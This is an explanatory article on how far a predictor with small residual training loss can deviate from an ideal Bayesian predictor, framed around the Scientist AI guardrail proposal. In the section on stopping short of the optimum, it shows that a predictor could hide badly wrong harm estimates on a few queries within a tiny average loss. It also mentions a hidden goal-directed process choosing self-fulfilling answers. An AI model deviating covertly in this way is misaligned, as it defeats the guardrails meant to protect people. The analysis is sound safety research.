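# How much behavioral freedom a small residual training loss permits

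## What is residual training loss, and why does it matter for safety?

A probabilistic predictor answers questions with probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow. Weather models work this way, and so do language models, which assign a probability to every word that could come next. Developers train such a system by scoring its probabilities against what actually happened and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the score. The score never quite reaches the best value any predictor could achieve, and the shortfall at the end of training is the residual training loss.

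If a system's residual training loss is small, how differently from an ideal predictor can it still behave? Part of the answer comes from arithmetic on probabilities. The question matters for AI safety because Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, and his colleagues have proposed building safe advanced AI around a predictor with a single, honest optimum. Their argument is simplest for a predictor that reaches this optimum, but no real system does.

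### How log loss scores a forecast

The usual score is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A probability of 1 percent gives a loss of 4.6 nats, and a probability of one in a million gives 13.8.

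Take a biased coin that lands heads with a true chance of 0.7. One forecaster knows this and says 0.7. Another says 0.6.

| Outcome | True chance | Log loss at 0.7 | Log loss at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.511 |
| Tails | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.916 |
| Average | | 0.611 | 0.632 |

The worse forecaster scores better whenever tails comes up, so a single toss is weak evidence of which forecaster is better. Over many tosses, the first forecaster's loss averages 0.611 nats. This is the coin's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. It is also the irreducible loss, the lowest average any forecaster can achieve, because the toss remains uncertain even to someone who knows the bias exactly. The second forecaster's average loss is 0.0216 nats higher. This difference is the excess loss, written ε and also called the residual loss.

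The split holds for any forecast. Write P(y) for the true probability of outcome y and Q(y) for the forecast. For each outcome, −ln Q equals −ln P plus ln(P/Q), and averaging over outcomes gives

Σ P(y)·(−ln Q(y)) = Σ P(y)·(−ln P(y)) + Σ P(y)·ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

The left side is the average log loss, and the first term on the right is the entropy. The last term is the KL divergence, written KL(P‖Q), which is the expected extra log loss from predicting with Q when outcomes follow P. For the coin, this divergence is 0.7·ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.1079 − 0.0863 = 0.0216.

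KL divergence is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Substituting Q/P for x shows that −KL(P‖Q) is at most the sum of the forecast probabilities minus the sum of the true ones, which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when Q = P everywhere. So a forecaster who cares only about log loss can do best only by reporting the true probabilities, which makes log loss attractive to anyone who wants honest forecasts.

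A forecast that was off by ten percentage points added only about 3 percent to the average loss. You cannot detect the error from the raw loss of 0.632 alone, because a perfect forecaster of a slightly less biased coin, with a true chance of roughly 0.67, would have the same average loss.

Users of a predictor mostly care about probabilities, not nats, so a second measure is useful. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For the coin it is 0.1. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome. If the true chances of sun, cloud and rain are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the forecast is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the distance is again 0.1, so the forecast probability of any event defined from those outcomes is off by at most ten percentage points. Pinsker's inequality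 uses the KL divergence to give an upper bound on this distance.

### Averaging over many questions

A useful predictor answers more than one question. Call each question, together with its context, a query, and call the frequencies with which training draws the various queries the training distribution, π. The excess loss of the whole predictor is then a weighted average of KL divergences:

ε = Σ π(x)·KL(P(·|x)‖Q(·|x)).

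Excess loss depends as much on how often each kind of query appears in training as on how large the predictor's errors are. Suppose a predictor is perfect on everything except coins like the one above, for which it predicts 0.6. If coins make up half the training distribution, ε is 0.0108 nats. If they make up one query in a thousand, ε is 0.0000216 nats. The predictor gives the same answers in both cases, but its excess loss is 500 times smaller in the second.

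### A predictor with one optimum

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates theories that explain the observed data, and its inference machine uses those theories to give probabilistic answers. The system could assist human researchers. It could also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by blocking outputs or actions whose predicted probability of harm is too high.

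A more recent, formal treatment by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, concentrates on one function, Q, called the Predictor. It takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability that y is true given x. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, gives the example of assigning a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030.

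Nobody knows the true chance of rain on that day, so Q is measured against the target posterior, written Pₙ for a dataset of n records, which replaces P in the formulas above. Pₙ gives the probabilities that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would hold after starting with a prior that favors short theories of the world and reweighting each theory by how well it explains the data. A residual loss of zero would therefore mean flawless reasoning from the available evidence, but the answers could still be wrong where the evidence is thin or the prior is poor. More computation brings Q closer to Pₙ, which itself changes as data is added.

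Bengio and colleagues argue that the target, the posterior, has "no separate reporting policy or downstream objective". Its answer to every query depends only on the prior, the data and the class of theories, not on what people will do with the answer. The design tries to keep the training process independent of those effects too. Most text enters the dataset as a record that somebody made a claim, so that the Predictor learns to explain human writing rather than imitate it. No training signal may reward the Predictor for the effects of deploying its answers.

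The central requirement concerns the training objective J, a non-negative measure of how far Q is from the target:

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than Pₙ.

The paper does not specify a formula for J. Average excess log loss against the posterior would satisfy the requirement, provided the training distribution gives every query some weight. If a query had no weight, two predictors could answer it differently and both score zero.

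Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper why uniqueness matters. If several answers were equally correct, a hidden goal-directed process inside the network could choose among them without raising the training loss, for example by picking whichever self-fulfilling prophecy served its goal. They identify one case where this could happen even at the optimum. A probability conditional on an impossible event is zero divided by zero, so any answer fits, and they want the system to reject such contradictory queries. For all other queries, the optimum allows only one answer.

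### Safety in the limit

In Appendix A, the 2026 paper derives a short safety result from the unique optimum. The designers specify a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of H compared with staying silent, where the log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the increase reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. LawZero gives the example of a query about whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would and a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the prediction.

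A second quantity, a_H(Q), covers the whole deployment. It is the rise in the log-odds of H from running the guarded Predictor, compared with a system that never answers anything, as judged by the posterior. Doubling a risk from one in a thousand to two in a thousand is a rise of about 0.69. The designers choose a maximum acceptable rise, A_safe. Writing Q_t for the Predictor after t steps of training, the result is that

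a_H(Q_t) → a_H(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe as training continues without end.

It rests on two premises. One is that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior's on the queries that matter. Bengio and colleagues state this as an assumption that the share of deployed queries with more than a vanishing error shrinks to zero. A falling training loss does not guarantee this by itself, because users may ask questions in different proportions from those in training.

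The other premise is that the guardrail is adequate under the posterior itself, a_H(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe. This is also a substantive assumption, because the rule checks releases one at a time. If increments added up, a hundred releases that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 would together raise them by 5, multiplying the odds by almost 150. Designers must therefore check or assume this premise for each harm and each deployment.

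The step from one premise to the other can also fail at the guardrail's threshold, where its decision can switch abruptly. If the posterior's risk estimate is exactly α, a Predictor extremely close to the posterior may release what the posterior would withhold. The limit argument needs such borderline cases to be absent or harmless, which seems a mild condition compared with the other two.

### Stopping short of the optimum

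Deployed networks never reach the limit of zero training loss. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast, that neural networks "are never going to be perfect". For this design, a positive loss is unavoidable because the posterior gives a proven theorem a probability of exactly 1, while the trainable Predictors in the 2026 paper output only numbers strictly between 0 and 1.

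Limited computing power adds larger errors. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues compared training to mapping a mountain range with only an altimeter. The learner may get the shape of a known peak slightly wrong, which is likely to produce small errors. It may also miss a whole mountain, meaning a good theory that it never considers, and this could leave the Predictor badly wrong on whatever that theory would have explained.

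Only one predictor achieves J = 0, but many achieve any given positive loss, and they can behave very differently. Suppose the posterior gives a probability of 0.7 on each of a million equally weighted queries, and a predictor has an excess loss of 0.0001 nats. It might answer about 0.6935 every time, a barely noticeable error, or it might answer 0.01 on 38 queries and 0.7 on the rest. Each of those 38 answers has an excess loss of about 2.6 nats, so the average over all million queries is still about 0.0001. If the queries are about the probability of harm, the second predictor would rate 38 actions as nearly safe even though the posterior gives each a 0.7 probability of harm.

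Residual loss matters for safety because a predictor with a small residual loss can answer as the ideal predictor would on almost every query and differently on a chosen few. Bengio replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that a dangerous system would have to depart "quite a bit" from the Bayesian predictor and that the training objective penalizes such departures. In the example, however, the whole penalty is a ten-thousandth of a nat. The example does not show that training would ever find the deviating predictor, and the 2026 paper has a separate loss-band theorem about how likely that is. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of that paper, accordingly describes a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

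An excess loss can be small on every query, on average, or in total. The predictor that always says 0.6935 has a small excess on every query, so none of its answers is far from the target. The predictor with 38 bad answers has a far larger excess on those queries, but the same average. Neither has a small total, because 0.0001 nats per query over a million queries adds up to 100 nats, enough for someone with the full record of outcomes to easily tell either predictor from the posterior. Excess loss adds up in the same way over a long text, where each word is a new query with the preceding words as its context. A small total is the most demanding standard because no query's excess can be negative, so none can exceed the total.

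The Scientist AI argument uses all three senses. Bengio and colleagues define J as an average of per-query losses over the training distribution. The guardrail compares one risk estimate at a time with α, so its reliability depends on the error at that query. A_safe caps the added risk from a whole deployment, over which small errors can accumulate. A low J directly limits the average error, but how far it limits the other two depends on further argument.

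## How can anyone tell how close a predictor is to the optimum?

Developers cannot read the excess loss ε from a training curve, because the curve plots total loss, which is the irreducible loss plus ε. If a language model averages 1.95 nats per token (a word or piece of a word), ε could be 0.25 nats with an irreducible loss of 1.70, or 0.10 nats with an irreducible loss of 1.85. A flat curve does not show which is true, because the curve flattens both near the irreducible loss and when a network of limited size has learned all it can.

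Comparing two models is easier, because the floor cancels out of the difference between their losses if both predict the same text. Developers can therefore know that a new model is 0.05 nats better than the old one without estimating the floor, but they need that estimate to know whether the new model is 0.3 or 0.03 nats from the best possible loss.

The loss floor depends on what the predictor gets to see. Someone who has read a whole novel can guess its last word better than someone who has read only the last sentence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor into a part that richer context could remove and a "subjective" part that would remain. Larger models and more training data change neither part. An estimate of the floor therefore applies only to the kind of text and amount of context it was made for.

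### Extrapolating from smaller models

The usual method is to train many models of different sizes, fit a curve to their losses and read off the level at which the curve would flatten out. Hoffmann and colleagues did this in 2022 with more than 400 language models. Their formula, called a scaling law, is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves an asymptote of 1.69 nats per token as the estimated irreducible loss.

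The same team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. At that size N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the two terms are 0.083 and 0.163. The implied excess is about 0.25 nats per token, and most of it comes from the limited amount of data.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors in a published chart, refitted the formula and got an asymptote of 1.817. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original lead authors confirmed, and rounding had made the printed coefficients less accurate. The table applies each version of the formula to a model of Chinchilla's size.

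| Version of the formula | Asymptote | Model-size term | Data term | Excess loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 fit, rounded | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 2022 fit, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.23 | 1.92 |
| 2024 re-fit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 1.97 |

The three versions give total losses within 3 percent of each other, but the re-fit lowers the estimated excess by more than a third. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 nats for their asymptote, about a fifth of the excess it implies.

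Excess is so sensitive because a lower floor combined with a slower decline looks almost the same as a higher floor with a faster one. Take two curves, with n as the number of parameters in billions:

- 1.80 + 0.400/n^0.35
- 1.75 + 0.465/n^0.308

Between 0.1 and 10 billion parameters, the two formulas never differ by more than 0.016 nats, less than 1 percent of the loss. But at 10 billion parameters, the upper formula implies an excess of 0.18 nats and the lower one 0.23. Small errors in the measured losses could easily determine which formula fits better.

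In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured this ambiguity in four published sets of training results. They fitted a curve to each set using the standard procedure, then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget in the data, the extreme estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

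Better fitting would remove some, but not all, of that disagreement, since the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose fitting errors were provably within 1 percent of the minimum, yet their estimates of the required computing power differed by a factor of 75.

### What a fitted asymptote measures

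Everything so far assumes that the formula has the right shape. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to the same losses on programming code. The 2022 formula gives a substantial floor, while the Farseer law gives one close to zero. The paper defends a floor near zero by arguing that in any finite collection of text, a long enough opening passage occurs only once, so whatever follows it is certain. That is true of the collection, but a predictor can exploit it only by memorizing the files, and even then it could not predict new code by the same programmers with certainty. The floor on new material is the relevant one for a predictor that has to answer new questions.

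A fitted asymptote is also the limit of one family of models trained in one way. If no model in that family can represent the ideal predictor at any size, the asymptote includes a permanent error on top of the irreducible loss. Subtracting the asymptote then underestimates ε, which is the dangerous direction for a safety argument. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) accordingly reports asymptotes that depend on the training data as well as the test data. In the rare cases where the available models do not allow a fit, it uses the lowest loss achieved as the floor. This is reasonable for comparing datasets, but it sets the best model's excess loss to zero by definition.

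The floor also changes with subject matter. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) uses simple statistics to estimate how much it shifts between general web text and clinical text. An estimate based on vocabulary size understates the shift the most, while one based on how well the file compressor gzip shrinks the text is off by only a small amount. For a model trained on a mixture of books, code and web pages, the floor depends on the proportions.

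Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Two models can predict a page equally well and have different losses per token because one tokenizer cuts the page into fewer tokens. Chinchilla's 1.69 nats per token therefore does not apply to a model with a different tokenizer. Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, which for plain English is nearly the number of characters.

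Contamination is harder to fix. If the test text was in the training data, a model may have partly memorized it, and its loss can fall below the irreducible loss on new text. An asymptote fitted to such losses is too low for new text.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) addresses several of these weaknesses. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo measured loss in nats per byte on web pages collected in August 2026, which reduces the overlap with training data, although new pages can still quote old ones. They also fitted one shared floor to 28 groups of models from five families, so it would not depend on a single architecture or training recipe. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, and floors from 0.260 to 0.352 fitted nearly as well. They then lowered the top of this range to 0.334, the lowest loss any model had achieved on such text, because the irreducible loss cannot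 be higher than a loss a model has achieved.

Delphi, one of the five families, includes three models with 9.7 billion parameters and an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte. Their average excess is therefore about 0.13 and could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.19, which is a usable estimate. The best model has a loss of 0.334, so the central estimate of its excess is 0.016, but it could be anywhere from zero to 0.074. The uncertainty about the floor does not shrink as models improve, so it matters most for the models closest to the optimum. The range of plausible floors for web text is hundreds of times wider than the 0.0001 nats that could hide 38 badly wrong answers in a million.

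### Measuring the entropy of text

Another approach measures the unpredictability of text without fitting a curve across model sizes. Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next character of a passage and, from their success, estimated the entropy of printed English at about 1 bit (0.69 nats) per character.

Counting how often each character follows each possible context would need no human guesses, but the number of contexts grows too fast with their length. With 93 characters, there are about 5 × 10^19 possible ten-character strings. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even texts of some million words contain too few samples. Sparse counts generally make the entropy estimate too low, because continuations that happen not to appear look impossible.

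Language models can play Shannon's game on much longer passages. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured four models' average loss on real text at each context length. On web text the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context, while on poetry it seemed to level off. Shannon had interpreted his own results as suggesting a plateau at around 100 characters. If the loss on web text never levels off, the lowest achievable loss depends on the context length, and web text has no single entropy per character.

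These measurements cannot determine the entropy, which is the lowest achievable expected loss, because a model's loss is only an upper bound on it, and the gap between the two is the unknown excess loss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses the same bound to estimate how fast entropy falls as context grows. That rate may be easier to estimate than the entropy itself.

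Similar losses across models are some evidence that the models are close to the optimum. Beyond 1,000 characters of context, three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested had almost identical losses. All three could be close to the lowest achievable loss, but models with similar designs and training data could also make the same mistakes.

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) calculates the entropy of text from a theoretical model, rather than from a language model's loss, and compares the result with Shannon's estimate. The theoretical model divides a text into nested chunks of meaning. The calculated entropy is not a bound, and its accuracy depends on the theory. Shannon's figure cannot be the floor for web text with long contexts, because the best loss in the 2026 measurements is lower, at 0.334 nats (0.48 bits) per byte.

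A model's own uncertainty is no substitute for the true entropy either. Scheibner and colleagues found that for three of their models, the average entropy of the predictions closely matched the average loss at long contexts. They point out that this would happen if the models were nearly ideal, but that it has other explanations. One is calibration. A calibrated predictor's 70 percent forecasts come true 70 percent of the time, and its average loss always equals the average entropy of its predictions. A predictor that ignores all context and uses each word's overall frequency as its probability is perfectly calibrated, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note, but it predicts text very poorly.

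Tests suggest that calibration errors account for little of the excess in current models. In small models that predict one character at a time, corrections based only on the model's stated probabilities removed less than 1 percent of the estimated excess. Better corrections might remove more, but this evidence suggests that most of the excess comes from the models' failure to use information in the context.

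### Evidence of a gap that needs no floor

Disagreement between models can prove that some excess loss exists even if nobody knows the irreducible loss. Suppose we combine several models' predictions of the same text by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Unless the models all agree, the combined prediction has a lower loss than their average loss. Its excess cannot be negative, so the models' average excess must be at least as large as that difference.

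For the three Delphi models, pooling lowered the loss from 0.4463 to 0.4355 nats per byte. Their average excess is therefore at least 0.0108, whatever the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that disagreement between models trained from different random starting points accounts for about 5 to 15 percent of the excess, with the larger shares mostly in larger models. These shares assume the highest plausible floor, 0.334, and would be smaller if the floor were lower.

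The remaining 85 to 95 percent consists of errors the models share, which pooling cannot reveal. Disagreement can show that a group of predictors is far from the optimum, but a lack of it doesn't show that they are close, since ten copies of one bad predictor would agree perfectly.

### Sources and tasks with a known floor

Researchers who generate the data themselves can calculate the floor instead of estimating it. Suppose a source emits A's and B's, repeating the previous letter with probability 0.9 and switching with probability 0.1. The floor is the source's entropy, −0.9·ln 0.9 − 0.1·ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats per letter. A predictor that always gives a repeat a probability of 0.85 has a loss of 0.336, so its excess is 0.011. A predictor that always gives each letter a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 and an excess of 0.368.

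A source like this lets researchers fairly test whether a training method gets closer to the optimum with more computing power, and whether a fitted asymptote matches the true entropy. The results don't carry over to language, because the designer knows every pattern in the source, while the excess loss on real text comes largely from patterns that nobody has listed. A network that comes within 0.0001 nats of the optimum on the repeating source may still be far from optimal on medical questions.

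For labelled tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a cat, the optimum can be bounded. The lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve is called the Bayes error, and it is above zero if some inputs are truly ambiguous. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that a very simple classifier, which copies the label of the most similar known example, gives bounds on the Bayes error. With unlimited data and two classes, this classifier's error rate is at least R and at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the Bayes error. If it is wrong 18 percent of the time, the Bayes error is therefore between 10 and 18 percent. The guarantee does not apply with limited data.

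Asking many people to label each item gives a more direct estimate, but a small panel misses rare opinions. If 5 percent of people would call a photograph a dog and the rest would call it a cat, ten labellers will all say cat 60 percent of the time, and the photograph will look unambiguous. The estimate also treats labellers' slips as real ambiguity, so it measures how well anyone could predict the labels, which may differ from how well they could predict the correct answers.

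Even knowing the exact Bayes error, the lowest possible error rate, would leave much of the excess log loss undetected. Suppose the correct probability of a label is 0.9 on every item and a classifier assigns it 0.6. The classifier still picks the more likely label each time, so its error rate is 10 percent, which equals the Bayes error. Its excess log loss, however, is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226 nats. The error rate depends only on whether each predicted probability is above or below 0.5, but a guardrail with a 1 percent threshold needs probabilities that are accurate near 1 percent.

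### A target whose minimum is known

The Scientist AI design seems to remove the need to estimate the lowest achievable loss. Its training objective J is zero only at the posterior, so the value of J would be the predictor's gap from the optimum.

Although the minimum of J is known, nobody can measure how far above it a trained Predictor is, because evaluating J exactly requires the posterior's answers. Computing even one of those answers means weighing every theory of the world in an enormous class. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior an "idealized intractable target" and leave quantifying the error from limited computing power to future work.

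Scoring the Predictor on new observations would not measure J either, because the posterior can be wrong about the world. Suppose the available evidence leaves the posterior probability of heads at 0.5 for a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. A Predictor that answers 0.6 has departed from its target, and its excess loss under the posterior is 0.020 nats. But its average loss on real tosses is 0.632 nats, lower than the posterior's 0.693, so the departure would look like an improvement.

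Developers would have to use a computable substitute. Variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior, gives each theory W a trial probability q(W) and minimizes

F(q) = Σ q(W)·ln( q(W) / (P₀(W)·P(data|W)) ) = KL(q‖Pₙ) − ln P₀(data).

Here P₀(W) is the prior probability of the theory, P(data|W) is the probability of the data under the theory, and Pₙ is the posterior over theories. A computer can estimate the sum by sampling theories from q. The last term contains P₀(data), the probability of the data averaged over all theories, which is as intractable as the posterior. F therefore has an unknown lower bound of −ln P₀(data), so developers can't tell how far F is above it, just as they couldn't with the training curve.

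A small example shows what such a substitute can miss. Two theories start out equally likely, one that a coin is fair and the other that it lands heads 90 percent of the time. The coin then lands heads three times in a row. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.0625 for the fair coin and 0.3645 for the biased one, for a total of 0.427. The posterior probabilities are 0.146 and 0.854, and the floor of F is −ln 0.427 = 0.85. A learner that never considered the biased coin puts all its probability on the fair one and gets F = 2.77. This is 1.92 nats above the floor, but the learner could work that out only by considering the theory it missed. It gives the next toss a 50 percent chance of heads, while the posterior gives 84 percent.

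Some substitutes have a known minimum of zero. If q(W) is the exact posterior, P₀(W)·P(data|W) divided by q(W) is the same for every theory, 0.427 in this example, so an objective can penalize any variation in that ratio. A learner that assigns 0.3 to the fair coin and 0.7 to the biased one gets ratios of 0.208 and 0.521, which the objective penalizes. A learner that considers only the fair coin has only one ratio and therefore no penalty, even though it omits the biased coin. A zero penalty shows that the learner correctly weighted the theories it considered relative to one another, but it is no evidence that the learner considered the right ones.

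Checks of logical consistency have a similar limit. The posterior's probabilities for a statement and its negation always add up to 1. If a Predictor answers 0.50 and 0.60, we can tell without knowing the posterior that at least one answer is off by 0.05 or more. But a Predictor that ignored all the data and reported the prior would pass every such test.

Developers can fully measure the gap on proven theorems and verified program outputs, because the posterior assigns these a probability of 1 and the whole loss is therefore excess. A Predictor that assigns a proven theorem a probability of 0.98 has an excess loss of −ln 0.98 = 0.020 nats on that query. Developers could track this number throughout training. However, the guardrail relies on the probability that releasing an answer causes harm, which proofs can rarely settle.

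Bengio and colleagues propose to handle the remaining error with conservative margins, so that the guardrail blocks an answer well before the estimated risk reaches the true limit, and with abstention where uncertainty is large. They would set the margin according to the approximation error, but no one yet has a way to measure that error for most of the queries relevant to the guardrail.

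## How far can one answer move for a given excess loss?

Suppose developers had a reliable upper limit on the excess loss for one query. They would still need to convert that limit from nats into probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality is the standard way to do so. If P is the target distribution, Q is the predictor's, and ε is KL(P‖Q), then the total variation distance satisfies

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(ε/2).

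The probabilities of any event under P and Q differ by at most √(ε/2). For the coin with a true chance of 0.7 and a forecast of 0.6, ε is 0.0216 and the limit is 0.104, just above the actual error of 0.1.

The limit scales with the square root of the excess loss, so making it ten times smaller requires making the excess loss a hundred times smaller. The table includes a second limit, √(1 − e^(−ε)), which Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published in 1978.

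| Excess loss (nats) | Largest change, Pinsker | Largest change, Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2 | no limit | 0.93 |
| 5 | no limit | 0.997 |

An excess of 0.25 nats is roughly what the 2022 scaling law implies for Chinchilla, so even a strong language model could be off by 35 percentage points on a token without violating the inequality. (That excess is an average over tokens, so strictly it limits only the average distance.)

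At an excess loss of 2 nats or more, Pinsker's limit is at least 1, so it rules nothing out. The Bretagnolle–Huber limit is tighter above about 1.59 nats and always stays below 1. Few predictors have an average excess that large, but a single bad answer easily can. The earlier answer of 0.01 to a query with a target of 0.7 had an excess loss of 2.6 nats. For that answer, the Bretagnolle–Huber limit is 0.96 and the actual change is 0.69.

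To prove the second bound, let B be the sum of √(P(y)·Q(y)) over all outcomes. Because the logarithm is concave, ln B is at least the average of ½·ln(Q/P) under P, which is −ε/2, so B² ≥ e^(−ε). For each outcome, P·Q equals the smaller of the two probabilities times the larger. The smaller ones add up to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives B² ≤ (1 − TV)(1 + TV). Therefore 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−ε).

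Many papers use a simpler version of the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, 1 − ½e^(−ε), which is never tighter. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2018) raises the ½ to about 0.69, which lowers the limit at 2 nats from 0.93 to 0.91. According to *On f-Divergences* (Sason, 2018), a 1970 bound by Igor Vajda is slightly tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber everywhere. It gives 0.90 at 2 nats. These refinements matter little for a well-trained predictor, whose excess loss is usually far smaller than 2 nats.

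Pinsker proved only a much weaker form of the inequality named after him. Imre Csiszár and Solomon Kullback obtained the explicit inequality in 1967, according to *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* (2012). The constant in Pinsker's own analysis was 204 times worse, according to *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015). With that constant, an excess loss of 0.01 nats would put no limit on how far one answer could move.

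Even the modern version can be loose. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper about training AI systems on human feedback that arrives late, uses the smaller of Pinsker's limit and the simplified Bretagnolle–Huber limit. In its simulations, the actual distance never exceeded this limit, but at small divergences the limit was about ten times the actual distance.

### The minimum cost of changing a probability

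Pinsker's inequality follows from a more informative fact about single events. Take any event A, and write p for its probability under the target and q for its probability under the predictor. The KL divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions is the binary divergence:

kl(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The excess loss on the full set of outcomes splits into this cost and two others:

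KL(P‖Q) = kl(p‖q) + p·(divergence within A) + (1 − p)·(divergence outside A).

"Within A" means comparing the two distributions given that A happened. Neither of the last two terms can be negative, so the excess loss is at least kl(p‖q).

The earlier weather forecast, which gave sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, has an excess loss of 0.0305 nats. Raising the chance of rain from 0.2 to 0.3 accounts for 0.0257 of this, and misjudging how likely sun is relative to cloud on a dry day accounts for the other 0.0047. Scaling sun and cloud down in proportion, to 0.4375 and 0.2625, would give an excess loss of 0.0257, the smallest possible for a forecast with a 0.3 chance of rain.

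This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz and colleagues describe as the principle that transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The transformation can be any calculation on the outcome. If the outcome is a paragraph, A could be the event that it recommends a particular drug. A predictor that changes the probability of this recommendation from p to q then has an excess loss of at least kl(p‖q), whichever words it uses.

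The same lower bound holds for the expected value of any quantity between 0 and 1, a result Gerchinovitz and colleagues credit to a 2018 paper by Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz. If a frost destroys 20 percent of a crop on average under the target and 30 percent under the predictor, the excess loss is again at least 0.0257 nats.

To derive Pinsker's inequality, let A contain every outcome that P makes more probable than Q does. Then p − q is the total variation distance, and it remains to show that kl(p‖q) is at least 2(p − q)². With q fixed, both the binary divergence and its slope in p are zero at p = q. Its second derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4 because p(1 − p) is at most ¼. The function 2(p − q)² also has zero value and slope at p = q, and its second derivative is exactly 4, so kl(p‖q) is never smaller than it.

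Replacing 1/(p(1 − p)) with 4 makes little difference when p is near 0.5. At p = 0.01, however, the expression is about 101, so Pinsker's inequality underestimates the excess loss from a small change in p by a factor of about 25.

### The exact range of answers

We can invert the binary divergence instead of approximating it. For a given target probability p and excess loss ε, the permitted answers are the values of q with kl(p‖q) ≤ ε. They form an interval around p, because kl(p‖q) is zero at q = p and convex in q.

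At p = 0.5, the endpoints are ½ ± ½√(1 − e^(−2ε)). For ε = 0.01, the interval runs from 0.430 to 0.570, almost the same as the interval from Pinsker's inequality.

Other values of p need a numerical search, and Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, recommends binary search. For p = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, an answer of 0.03 has an excess loss of 0.0092 nats, which is permitted, and an answer of 0.04 has 0.0166, which is not. The midpoint, 0.035, has 0.0128, which also exceeds ε. Repeatedly halving the interval gives an upper limit of 0.0311, and a similar search below p gives a lower limit of 0.0016.

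| Target probability | Exact range at 0.01 nats | Pinsker | Refined Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.430 to 0.570 | 0.429 to 0.571 | 0.400 to 0.620 |
| 0.01 | 0.0016 to 0.0311 | 0 to 0.081 | 0 to 0.044 |

The exact range cannot be narrowed without further information, because a predictor can reach every answer in it by rescaling the probabilities of the other outcomes proportionally. For the rarer event, Pinsker's upper limit is more than twice the exact one. Its lower limit is also misleading because it allows an answer of zero, which would have an infinite expected loss.

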